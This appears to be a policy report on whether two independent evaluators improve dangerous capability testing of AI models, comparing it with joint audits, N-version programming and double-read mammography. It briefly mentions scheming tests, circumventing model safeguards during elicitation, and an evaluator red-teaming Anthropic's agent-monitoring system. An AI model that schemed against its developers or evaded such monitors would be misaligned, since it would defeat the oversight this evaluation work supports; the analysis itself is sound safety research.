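# Does Requiring Two Independent Evaluators Improve Dangerous Capability Assessments?

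## What a dangerous capability assessment is and what a second evaluator could add

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone build a biological weapon. The evaluator, meaning the organisation that runs the test, usually compares the result with a stated threshold. The developer uses that comparison when deciding whether to release the model and which safeguards to add. Developers test their own models, and since 2023 government institutes and nonprofit organisations have tested them too, mostly with the developer's cooperation.

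These tests can fail to reveal an ability the model has, and a developer may then release the model because the result was reassuring. Other fields with a similar problem often use two examiners. Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and France makes large companies hire two audit firms. Such a rule for AI would require two independent evaluators to assess a model. Its value depends on what a single test can establish and how the evaluators would divide the work.

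### How a test runs

Evaluators concentrate on cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and autonomous AI research, in which a model builds better models. AI research is an indirect risk because models that speed up their own improvement could gain other dangerous abilities faster than anyone can prepare for them. OpenAI lists biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement among the subjects that outside organisations test for it, along with scheming, which means covertly working against the developer's intentions. Unlike capability assessments, tests for scheming examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

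The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, sets out the steps of a test in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers roughly its first year of work. Staff begin with a risk model, a description of one path from an AI capability to real harm. They derive a threshold from it, such as an ability that would remove a barrier that now hinders malicious people. The risk model also shapes the test. For example, if the feared attacker is a beginner, the prompts should imitate a beginner's.

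The evaluator then needs access to the model, usually through an API, which lets it send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's output. The tasks vary by subject. For biology and chemistry, evaluators ask the model sets of questions and sometimes run uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. For cyberattack, the institute makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. For AI research, METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

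A model on its own only produces text. To let it act, the evaluator builds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. The evaluator also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may produce in one attempt. Much of the remaining work is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. The AI Security Institute mentions several methods for this, including better prompts, different settings, additional training, ways around the model's safeguards, and improvements to the scaffold.

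Scoring is simple when a program can check whether the model found the flag. For open-ended answers, the institute uses language models as graders, with rubrics from domain experts, and calibrates these graders against human scores. Evaluators then compare the score with a baseline, such as the performance of human experts or earlier models, and reach a verdict. The institute described specifying in advance which results would count as above a threshold as a long-term goal. Verdicts therefore still involved judgement, and two evaluators with identical scores could disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

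### Why a success proves more than a failure

Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of server, but only with a debugging tool and a large token budget. Evaluator A provides neither, the model fails all twenty attempts, and A reports that it is below the threshold. This is a miss, or false negative, caused by under-elicitation, which means that A's test drew out less than the model can do. Evaluator B provides both, and the model succeeds in three of twenty attempts. But if B had left the server's password in a file by mistake and the model had simply read it, B's report would be a false alarm, or false positive, because the model would not have shown the skill the task was supposed to measure.

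If B's three successes are valid, they prove that the model has the capability, despite A's twenty failures. A model can do something if it does it in at least one set-up, so one genuine success is enough. Failures show only that the model did not succeed with the prompts, tools and budget the evaluator used. They make the capability less likely, and are stronger evidence the harder the evaluator tried and the more approaches they used, but they cannot rule it out.

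Successes can mislead too if the test is not valid. The AI Security Institute warns that evaluators overestimate a model's abilities when they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, and it keeps separate tasks for the two purposes. Some tasks are also stand-ins, because directly testing the ability to cause large-scale harm would itself be dangerous. Success on a stand-in shows that the model can do that task, but experts still have to argue that it could do the harmful one.

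The institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to the ceiling that a well-motivated actor might reach. Yet it began with light automated tests that took a few days, and moved on to weeks of manual work only if the results were concerning or surprising. If the light tests missed a capability, the search could end before anyone had tried hard to find it, a problem the institute left open.

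### The conditions outside evaluators work under

How thoroughly an outside evaluator can test a model depends largely on the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) sorts the limits into model access, information and time.

Most outside evaluators have black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. With this access, a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens looks the same as one that does not know the answer, so some developers supply a "helpful-only" version without the training that produces refusals. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. The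 probabilities allow a more precise estimate of a capability from fewer attempts, and the extra training can bring out abilities that prompting does not. White-box access gives a full view of the internals, which allows the most thorough tests but carries the greatest risk that the developer's secrets leak.

Information covers the training data, the way the developer will deploy the model, its safeguards and the developer's own test results. Outsiders may get very little of this. In one case that Charnock and colleagues cite, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but did not share those results. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less to test it. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new methods, build a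 scaffold for the particular model or rerun tests that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues also argue that one kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. Internal results, for example, are of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them.

Evaluators' access has since improved, but unevenly. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's raw reasoning, which is close to the most that black-box access can offer (METR, 2026). Testing periods remain short, though. METR had ten business days of API access to each of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. For Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) reports that Apollo Research, which specialises in evaluating scheming, gave no formal assessment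 of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

Developers also have some control over the write-up. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries of both Claude tests before METR signed off on them, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing through the API creates another problem, because the developer can see the evaluator's questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August pilot in which the evaluator AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, though the setup still required some trust in Google.

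Since the spring, embedded assessments have developed alongside API testing. In these, the evaluator's staff work inside the company, with access to its systems, documents and employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the first to March, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and named two further evaluators, SecureBio, which works on biological risk, and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

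In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that OpenAI's version is far narrower than the "employee-like access" its chief executive had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. For dangerous capabilities, the programme's scope may be a more important limit than its access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives the scope as alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the programme adds little to testing what an attacker could do with a model.

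### Three arrangements that all involve two evaluators

Financial auditing has separate terms for three ways of using two auditors. *Joint Audit*, a research review by Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues (2013), defines a joint audit as one in which two or more independent auditors coordinate their plans, share the work, review each other and sign a single report for which they are jointly liable. In a double audit, each auditor does the entire audit. In a dual audit, each examines a distinct set of financial information and gives a separate opinion. All three arrangements can be used to evaluate AI models, where "split evaluation" is a plainer name for the dual form.

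In a joint evaluation of the imaginary model above, A might run the server tasks while B runs another set, and then each would check the other's records. B could catch many problems this way, such as a faulty grader, a crashed scaffold, or perhaps the missing debugging tool. But B can't always tell from reading a log of twenty failures what would have turned them into successes, and if B doesn't suspect a problem, neither evaluator will make the attempt that would have worked.

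In a double evaluation, B tests the server tasks from scratch, with its own scaffold and its own budget. Only this arrangement provides two separate chances of success on the same question. It also produces open disagreements, which show the developer where to look. It is the most expensive of the three, and it cannot catch a capability that both evaluators miss for the same reason, for instance because the developer gave both a version of the model that refuses the request.

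In a split evaluation, A would assess cyberattack capabilities and B would assess biological ones. This brings in expertise that A lacks and can reveal dangers in an area that A would have neglected, but it would not correct A's miss on the server. A reader of two reassuring reports may also believe that two organisations checked each question, when only one did.

Much current practice is closest to the split form. OpenAI's four embedded assessors each cover their own subject. A September open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks companies to embed several organisations "across a range of priority risk areas", which also divides the work. It also calls for evaluators to be free to share how their conclusions differ, which presupposes some overlap in what they assess. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded one such overlap, in which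 the UK institute and Apollo Research both tested pre-release snapshots from Anthropic.

The AI Evaluator Forum uses "independent" to mean independent of the developer, with no ownership ties, no other significant business and no payment that depends on the findings. Two evaluators can meet these conditions and still depend on each other if they share tasks or software, or if one sees the other's result early. A more obvious form of this dependence has occurred in auditing. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues cite a 1993 French report which found that the two joint auditors belonged to the same network in 20 per cent of the country's 100 largest firms.

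### Hopes and doubts

The main hope is that a second evaluator would find things the first missed. Charnock and colleagues argue in the January paper that outside reviewers bring different expertise and methods, which can expose blind spots in a developer's own tests. The same reasoning applies to adding a second outside reviewer.

A second evaluator might also reduce capture, in which an evaluator's judgement gradually shifts towards the interests of the company it examines. An evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill for its next round of access has a reason to be lenient. If another organisation is examining the same model, a lenient evaluator risks being embarrassed by a more critical report. But adding an evaluator could also make capture worse. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues describe a theoretical model of joint audits in which the client shops for the more convenient opinion and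 the two auditors compete to please it.

A second evaluator might still add credibility, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest how. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was weak evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had less reason to doubt its conclusion. But METR's disagreement was over how to interpret evidence, which is different from making a second attempt to elicit a capability. Outsiders may also be unable to check such an opinion. Anthropic redacted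 from a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

One reason a second evaluator might add less than hoped is convergence, in which evaluators agree because they influence each other or share methods, not because both found the truth. Two matching reports would then be little stronger evidence than one. An evaluator that already knows the first result was "below threshold" may stop looking sooner. Shared tools could have a similar effect even if the evaluators never communicate. The AI Security Institute, for example, publishes its testing software for other evaluators to use, which saves effort but may also spread the same weaknesses.

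The other doubt is free-riding, where each evaluator does less work because it expects the other to do it. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues report a concern that one joint auditor will rely on the other's work, making the evidence less reliable, especially when one firm is smaller and less efficient. An AI evaluator with ten business days and five tasks would have an obvious incentive to leave the slow, expensive elicitation to its partner. If both do this, the pair may search less thoroughly than a single evaluator that knew it was working alone.

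## How much a second examiner can catch: the calculation

Even if both evaluators work as hard as they would alone and neither sees the other's result, the second can add only what the first missed. The gain therefore depends on how often the two miss the same capabilities. A short formula gives the size of that gain and the point at which a regulator would do better to give the second evaluator's budget to the first.

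### The chance that both miss

Suppose models have a large set of dangerous capabilities, of which evaluator A misses a share m₁ and evaluator B misses a share m₂. If their misses are independent, B misses the same share of the capabilities A missed as of those A found, so the share missed by both is m₁ × m₂. If each evaluator misses 30 per cent, only 9 per cent are missed by both.

In practice, B is probably more likely to miss a capability if A missed it. To allow for this, score each evaluator 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the share that both miss. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far the two scores rise and fall together. The covariance, in turn, is the correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) multiplied by the two standard deviations. For a score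 that is 1 with probability m and otherwise 0, the standard deviation is √(m(1−m)). Putting these together:

P(both miss) = m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1−m₁)·m₂(1−m₂))

The correlation is 0 if the two sets of misses are unrelated, 1 if the evaluators miss exactly the same capabilities, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) uses the same sum of a product and a covariance for a safety system that fails only if two programs fail at once.

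For two evaluators who each miss 30 per cent, the formula reduces to 0.09 + 0.21ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | B's chance of missing what A missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

Even at a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the second evaluator finds about a third of what the first missed. But nobody can calculate ρ from two evaluation reports, because nobody knows which capabilities both evaluators missed. Mammography researchers can estimate it better because many missed cancers show up later.

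### One evaluator with twice the budget

Two full evaluations cost roughly twice as much as one, so the fair comparison is with a single evaluator who has twice the budget. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doubling the budget would cut one evaluator's miss rate from 30 to 15 per cent. The pair's miss rate, 0.09 + 0.21ρ, equals 0.15 when ρ is about 0.29, so the pair misses less than the better-funded single evaluator only when ρ is below that.

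The break-even correlation depends heavily on how much a single evaluator would improve with twice the budget. If doubling the budget would cut the single evaluator's miss rate only to 20 per cent, two evaluators would miss less at any correlation up to about 0.52. If it would cut the rate to 10 per cent, two evaluators would miss less only at correlations below about 0.05. The case for a second evaluator is therefore strongest when the first has already tried most of what it knows how to do, and weakest when the first ran out of time, as an evaluator with ten business days may well have done.

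The quality of the second evaluator matters too. If B misses half of the capabilities instead of 30 per cent, and its misses are unrelated to A's, the two together miss 15 per cent, the same as the better-funded single evaluator. Any positive correlation between their misses makes the pair worse than that single evaluator. A two-evaluator rule could easily do no better than the single evaluator if the second organisation has less access or less skill.

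### What to do when the two disagree

These figures apply if the developer treats a capability as present whenever either evaluator reports it. Other rules trade misses against false alarms. Suppose that each evaluator also wrongly reports 5 per cent of the capabilities that a model lacks, and that all errors are independent. Under arbitration, a third evaluator of the same quality repeats the test whenever the first two disagree.

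| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 30% | 5% |
| Either one suffices | 9% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree | 51% | 0.25% |
| Third evaluator arbitrates | 21.6% | 0.7% |

Requiring both evaluators to agree leads to more misses than using one, because either can veto the other's discovery. Arbitration improves on a single evaluator in both columns, but it reduces misses by less than half as much as the "either one suffices" rule. Positive correlation between the evaluators makes them disagree less often, which narrows the differences between the rules.

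Engineers choose among such rules according to which error is more dangerous. In the reactor protection systems that Littlewood and colleagues describe, either of two programs can shut the reactor down on its own. Knight and Leveson (1986) report in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red when the results differed. A needless red light delays a train, which is much less dangerous than a collision.

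For a dangerous capability, "either one suffices" is the right starting rule, because one valid success outweighs any number of failures, including an arbiter's. The success does need to be checked for validity, which a reviewer can do by reading the logs. Suppose the reviewer throws out four in five of the invalid successes and keeps every valid one. Misses then stay at 9 per cent, far lower than if a third evaluator cast a deciding vote, and false alarms fall to just under 2 per cent.

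The rule fits less well when evaluators agree on the scores but disagree about whether the model has crossed a threshold, because the more alarming judgement is not necessarily correct.

### Why separate work can still fail together

ρ may not be close to zero even if the evaluators never communicate and share no tools. Software engineers once assumed that teams working separately would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and a computer takes a majority vote among the outputs. The engineers hoped that the majority would rarely be wrong.

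Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this hope was too optimistic. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. For any input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose programs would get it wrong. Two programmers picked at random both get that input wrong with probability θ(x)². The average of this probability over all inputs is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive, and even programs written in complete isolation will fail together more often than independence predicts.

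Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But when the coins are tossed together, both land tails 26 per cent of the time, rather than 25, because they share the same condition.

The effect can be much larger for evaluators. Suppose that half of all dangerous capabilities are easy to elicit and half are hard, and that a typical evaluator misses 5 per cent of the easy ones and 55 per cent of the hard ones. Each evaluator misses 30 per cent overall, as before. Two evaluators both miss 0.25 per cent of the easy half and 30.25 per cent of the hard half, which averages to 15.25 per cent. This gives a ρ of about 0.30, just high enough for the single evaluator with the doubled budget to miss fewer capabilities than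 the pair. Blinding and separate ownership would not help here, because the correlation arises from some capabilities being harder to elicit than others.

Adding still more examiners helps less than it would if their failures were independent. For one spread of difficulty that they considered plausible, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority-voting system would need seventeen programs to reach the reliability that independence predicts for five. Evaluators who follow the "either one suffices" rule do not need a majority, but if every existing method fails to elicit the same 5 per cent of capabilities, no number of evaluators using those methods will get the miss rate below 5 per cent.

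Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation could capture how failures coincide, because the chance of failing together varies from input to input. The both-miss formula is exact for a given pair of evaluators and a given set of capabilities. But a ρ measured on cyberattack tasks may not hold for biology tasks, and the correlation between two evaluators does not determine how much a third would add.

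### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. They gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

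Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

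Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Sharing a teacher does not explain this, since all the common faults that the researchers had analysed involved programs from both universities. Experience did not help programmers much in avoiding shared faults either, as the most experienced real-time programmer's work contained several that others had also made.

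The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of its inventors, and several of his former students. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise with a small problem and too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, in which identical faults were rare.

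*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) was Knight and Leveson's response to their critics, and it noted that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs, and quite different faults can cause failures on the same input. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, had also reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

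Knight and Leveson had a much stronger case than their critics on the narrow question of independence, because the critics had not tested it. It was still unclear whether a stricter process would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson also claimed less than people sometimes suggest. They said that their result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that extra versions are useless. In their data, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a majority vote among three.

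Mark Joseph, one of the critics and a former student of Avizienis, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failing programs make similar errors, because different wrong answers will not form a majority. Evaluators lack this protection because two evaluators who miss a capability both report that they did not find it, so there is no disagreement to expose the error.

Recent repetitions with AI in place of students have found the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents and accepted 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Voting in groups of three still cut the mean number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence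 in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used twelve models and 224 programming problems. Majority voting achieved less than half the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written all the versions.

### Choosing examiners who differ

The last figure suggests that the degree of difference between the examiners matters. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. The covariance between the two functions replaces the variance in the earlier result, and it can be negative if what is hard for one method is easy for the other.

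In the evaluator example, suppose that A misses 5 per cent of the first half of capabilities and 55 per cent of the second, while B does the reverse. Each still misses 30 per cent overall, but together they miss only 2.75 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if their misses were independent and 15.25 per cent if they found the same things hard. Littlewood and colleagues warned in their 2001 review that no real project could assume such a convenient pattern. But if the methods are equally good, two examiners using different methods should do better on average than two using the same one, even if the covariance is positive.

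The closest test of this idea for evaluators looked at people finding faults in programs rather than writing them. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used data on 63 students who looked for 16 planted faults in two railway-signalling programs. Twenty-seven had learned to check the code by reading it and 36 to test it by running it. A typical checker missed 43 per cent of the faults and a typical tester 48 per cent, but they missed different ones. Checkers missed one fault 15 per cent of the time, while testers missed it 94 per cent of the time.

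The researchers used these miss rates to calculate the share of faults that two people working separately would both miss. It was 24.4 per cent for two checkers, 30.6 per cent for two testers and 18.9 per cent for one of each. In the both-miss formula, these figures correspond to a ρ of about 0.26 for two checkers, 0.29 for two testers and −0.07 for the mixed pair. If those correlations held for evaluators who each miss 30 per cent, a pair using the same method would miss 14 or 15 per cent and a mixed pair less than 8 per cent. Sixteen faults and a group of students are weak evidence for the exact values, but the difference between same-method and mixed pairs is large.

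Two different methods do not always find more faults than the same method used twice. When Littlewood and colleagues recalculated for a program with more of the faults that testers find easily, two testers left 19.2 per cent of faults unfound, against 19.4 per cent for a mixed pair. The simplified calculation somewhat overstated how well same-method pairs perform, so this is close to a tie. Still, if the second method is poor at finding the faults actually present, that weakness can outweigh the benefit of using a different method.

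A single evaluator with a doubled budget may get much of the benefit of a mixed pair, without a second organisation, if it spends the extra money on a different approach. If it repeats its first approach, it resembles two checkers, and its returns will diminish quickly. Two organisations that use the same scaffold and prompts may be little better than one that runs its test twice.

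## What a second reader adds in mammography

Breast screening tests pairs of evaluators who use the same method, on a far larger scale than the railway-signalling experiment did. Two specialists with the same training read the same mammogram, a breast X-ray, and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Programmes across Europe, Australia and New Zealand work this way, though in some the second reader can see the first reader's decision. When the readers disagree, most programmes send the case to a third reader or a group for arbitration, while some recall the woman anyway.

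The evidence from mammography is unusually good because many missed cancers are later found. Biopsies show which of the recalled women have cancer, and medical records show which of the others receive a diagnosis before their next screening, usually two or three years later. Researchers can therefore count cancers that both readers missed, but the count is incomplete, which makes the readers look more accurate than they are. Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms* that a cancer is more likely to be found if a reader flagged it, because flagging leads to tests. A slow-growing cancer that neither reader noticed may also cause no symptoms until the next screening, when it will count as new.

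### The Dutch study

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. Two radiologists from a team of thirteen read each examination without seeing the other's decision. The programme used the "either one suffices" rule, recalling a woman if either radiologist wanted to.

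The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer, which raised the number of cancers found by 13 per cent. False alarms rose from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000 women. The extra recalls included between six and seven false alarms for each cancer found, compared with fewer than four for the first readers.

Another 162 cancers appeared between screenings. Six more were found at screening after a mammographer disagreed with both radiologists. Mammographers, who take the images, also note whether they would recall the woman. If a mammographer wanted a recall and neither radiologist did, a supervising radiologist looked again. This led to 22 recalls, which found the six cancers. The numbers are tiny, but an examiner with different training had noticed something that two specialists missed. The radiologists could also see the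 mammographers' notes, so even these blinded pairs could be influenced by the same information.

Of the 866 known cancers, the first reader found 71 per cent and the two readers together found 81 per cent. If the second reader had been as skilled as the first and their misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 92 per cent. Putting the actual figures into the both-miss formula gives a ρ of about 0.54. The second reader found 82 of the 250 cancers the first had missed, or roughly a third. The first reader alone would have matched the pair if extra time or better equipment had cut that reader's misses by a third.

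Coolen and colleagues could not be sure how the first readers would have performed alone, because radiologists may read differently when there is no second reader to catch their mistakes.

### The correlation in other countries

*Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) gives average detection rates for single readers and for pairs in three other programmes, based on about 3.2 million examinations. It too includes cancers that appeared between screenings, and it counts a pair as finding a cancer if either reader flagged it. The same formula therefore applies if we again assume that the readers are equally skilled.

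| Programme | One reader finds | Either reader finds | Independent readers would find | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 71% | 81% | 92% | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 63% | 70% | 86% | 0.69 |
| England | 78% | 83% | 95% | 0.72 |
| Norway | 70% | 82% | 91% | 0.46 |

These correlations are approximate because they come from averages over readers and pairs of varying skill. Using the study's simulated results for random pairs instead lowers the English figure to about 0.60 and hardly changes the other two. In every programme, though, the second reader found well under half of what the first had missed.

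Norway has the lowest correlation of the three programmes and is the only one in which neither reader could see the other's decision. This blinding may not be the main reason for the difference, because Norwegian readers also flag more images, since a consensus meeting reviews every flag before anyone is recalled.

### Cancers that nobody could have seen

Many of the cancers that both readers did not detect were not visible on the image. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, 2025) had three experienced radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women whose cancers appeared between screenings. The researchers mixed in 90 normal mammograms so that the radiologists would not expect to find something every time. In 82 of the 119 cases (69 per cent), the radiologists decided that nothing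 on the image called for further tests. They classed the other 37 as potentially missed, but 15 of those were not reading errors, because the programme had done further tests on the women at the time without finding the cancer.

If the same proportions apply to the Dutch study, only about 50 of its 162 between-screen cancers were visible. Counting only those would lower ρ from 0.54 to about 0.27, and the second reader would have found nearly 60 per cent of the visible cancers that the first missed. This is a rough estimate from a small Swiss sample, but it suggests that a good part of the correlation comes from the limits of the image rather than from readers making the same mistakes.

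The higher figure describes how many cancers the whole programme misses, which is what matters to the women being screened. The lower figure is a better guide to how much two similar readers differ in what they notice.

Radiologists have to work with the image they are given, but a second AI evaluator can change the test. The mammography correlations may therefore understate the benefit of a second evaluator when evaluators build their own tests, but they are a reasonable warning when evaluators share a test or only review each other's logs.

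### What arbitration does

The Dutch programme accepted the extra false alarms, but English centres use arbitration to reduce them. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) reports the results for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76 per cent of the women. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19 per cent, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08 per cent, below the first reader's rate. Of the 7,055 cancers found, 627 (8.9 per cent) had been flagged only by the second reader.

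So the English programme found more cancers than its first readers would have found alone, while recalling fewer women. But the 7,055 cancers include only those that screening detected, not any that one reader spotted and the arbiters dismissed, so these figures do not show how many cancers were missed because of arbitration. A study led by Nuala Healy, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*, offers some reassurance, since it found that consensus review reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection.

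These results don't support giving a third AI evaluator a casting vote. A third opinion is useful in screening because a flag on an image is only an opinion until further tests are done. A model's valid success at a dangerous task is more like a positive biopsy, which more radiologists' opinions would not overturn.

### Whether the extra cancers matter

A smaller study in Barcelona is less favourable to double reading. Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, compared the results of double reading for 28,636 women with what would have happened if the first reader had decided alone. Double reading found 148 cancers and single reading would have found 137, a difference in detection rate that was not statistically significant (p = 0.77). Posso and colleagues concluded that double reading did not appear to be cost-effective.

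The lack of significance is weak evidence that the second reader added nothing. The gain was 8 per cent, not far below the English figure, and with so few cancers in the study, a gain of that size was unlikely to reach significance. When Posso and colleagues compared the share of known cancers detected, the difference was significant: 94.8 per cent with two readers and 87.8 per cent with one. Their argument about cost is stronger. Each additional cancer cost €16,684 to find, about twice the average cost per cancer with single reading. But costs vary between programmes. In the Netherlands, radiologists account for less than a tenth of the €66 cost of a screening examination, so Coolen and colleagues doubted that dropping the second reader would save much.

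Posso and colleagues also tested a cheaper compromise, with double reading only for women attending their first screening. This option found only one more cancer than single reading, although a second opinion might be expected to help these women most because they have no earlier images for comparison. The other ten extra cancers found by double reading everyone were in women who had been screened before. Eleven cancers are too few to show where second readers are most useful, but the result is a reason not to assume that the hardest-looking cases are the ones to check twice.

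A more serious objection is that the additional cancers may be less dangerous. In the English cohort, 30.5 per cent of the cancers that only the second reader flagged were ductal carcinoma in situ, which has not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22 per cent of the others. The invasive cancers that only the second reader flagged were smaller and tended to be lower grade, which usually means slower growth. In Barcelona, six of the eleven extra cancers were in situ. Some such cancers would never have harmed the woman. Detecting them is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment she did not need.

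But the extra cancers cannot all have been harmless. The evidence review for the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) found that double reading with consensus or arbitration detected 8 per cent more cancers than single reading and was followed by 22 per cent fewer cancers between screenings (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 36 per cent). That number would not fall if second readers found only cancers that would never have caused trouble. The Dutch figures also support this, since 15 per cent of the invasive cancers that second readers added were of the highest grade, a share similar to that in the first readers' cancers.

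The guideline's evidence also has weaknesses. The between-screen figure comes from three observational studies, the accuracy data predate digital mammography, and the reviewers found no estimates of the effect on deaths. Ten panel members called the benefit small, nine called it moderate and one abstained.

Overdiagnosis has no close counterpart in capability testing. Small, slow-growing tumours are harder to see and less likely to kill, so the cancers that one reader misses tend to be milder. There is no similar reason to expect hard-to-elicit capabilities to be less dangerous. If a model needs an unusual tool to break into a server, the break-in is just as harmful once an attacker has the tool. Finding an extra capability could therefore be more beneficial than finding an extra cancer.

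### Whether the choice of partner matters

Radiologists vary in skill, but a 2023 study by Gommers and colleagues found no significant difference between pairing them deliberately and pairing them at random. The study sorted readers in Sweden, England and Norway by how many cancers they found and how many images they flagged. It then used 3.6 million examinations to compare pairs of similar readers and pairs of opposite readers with random pairs.

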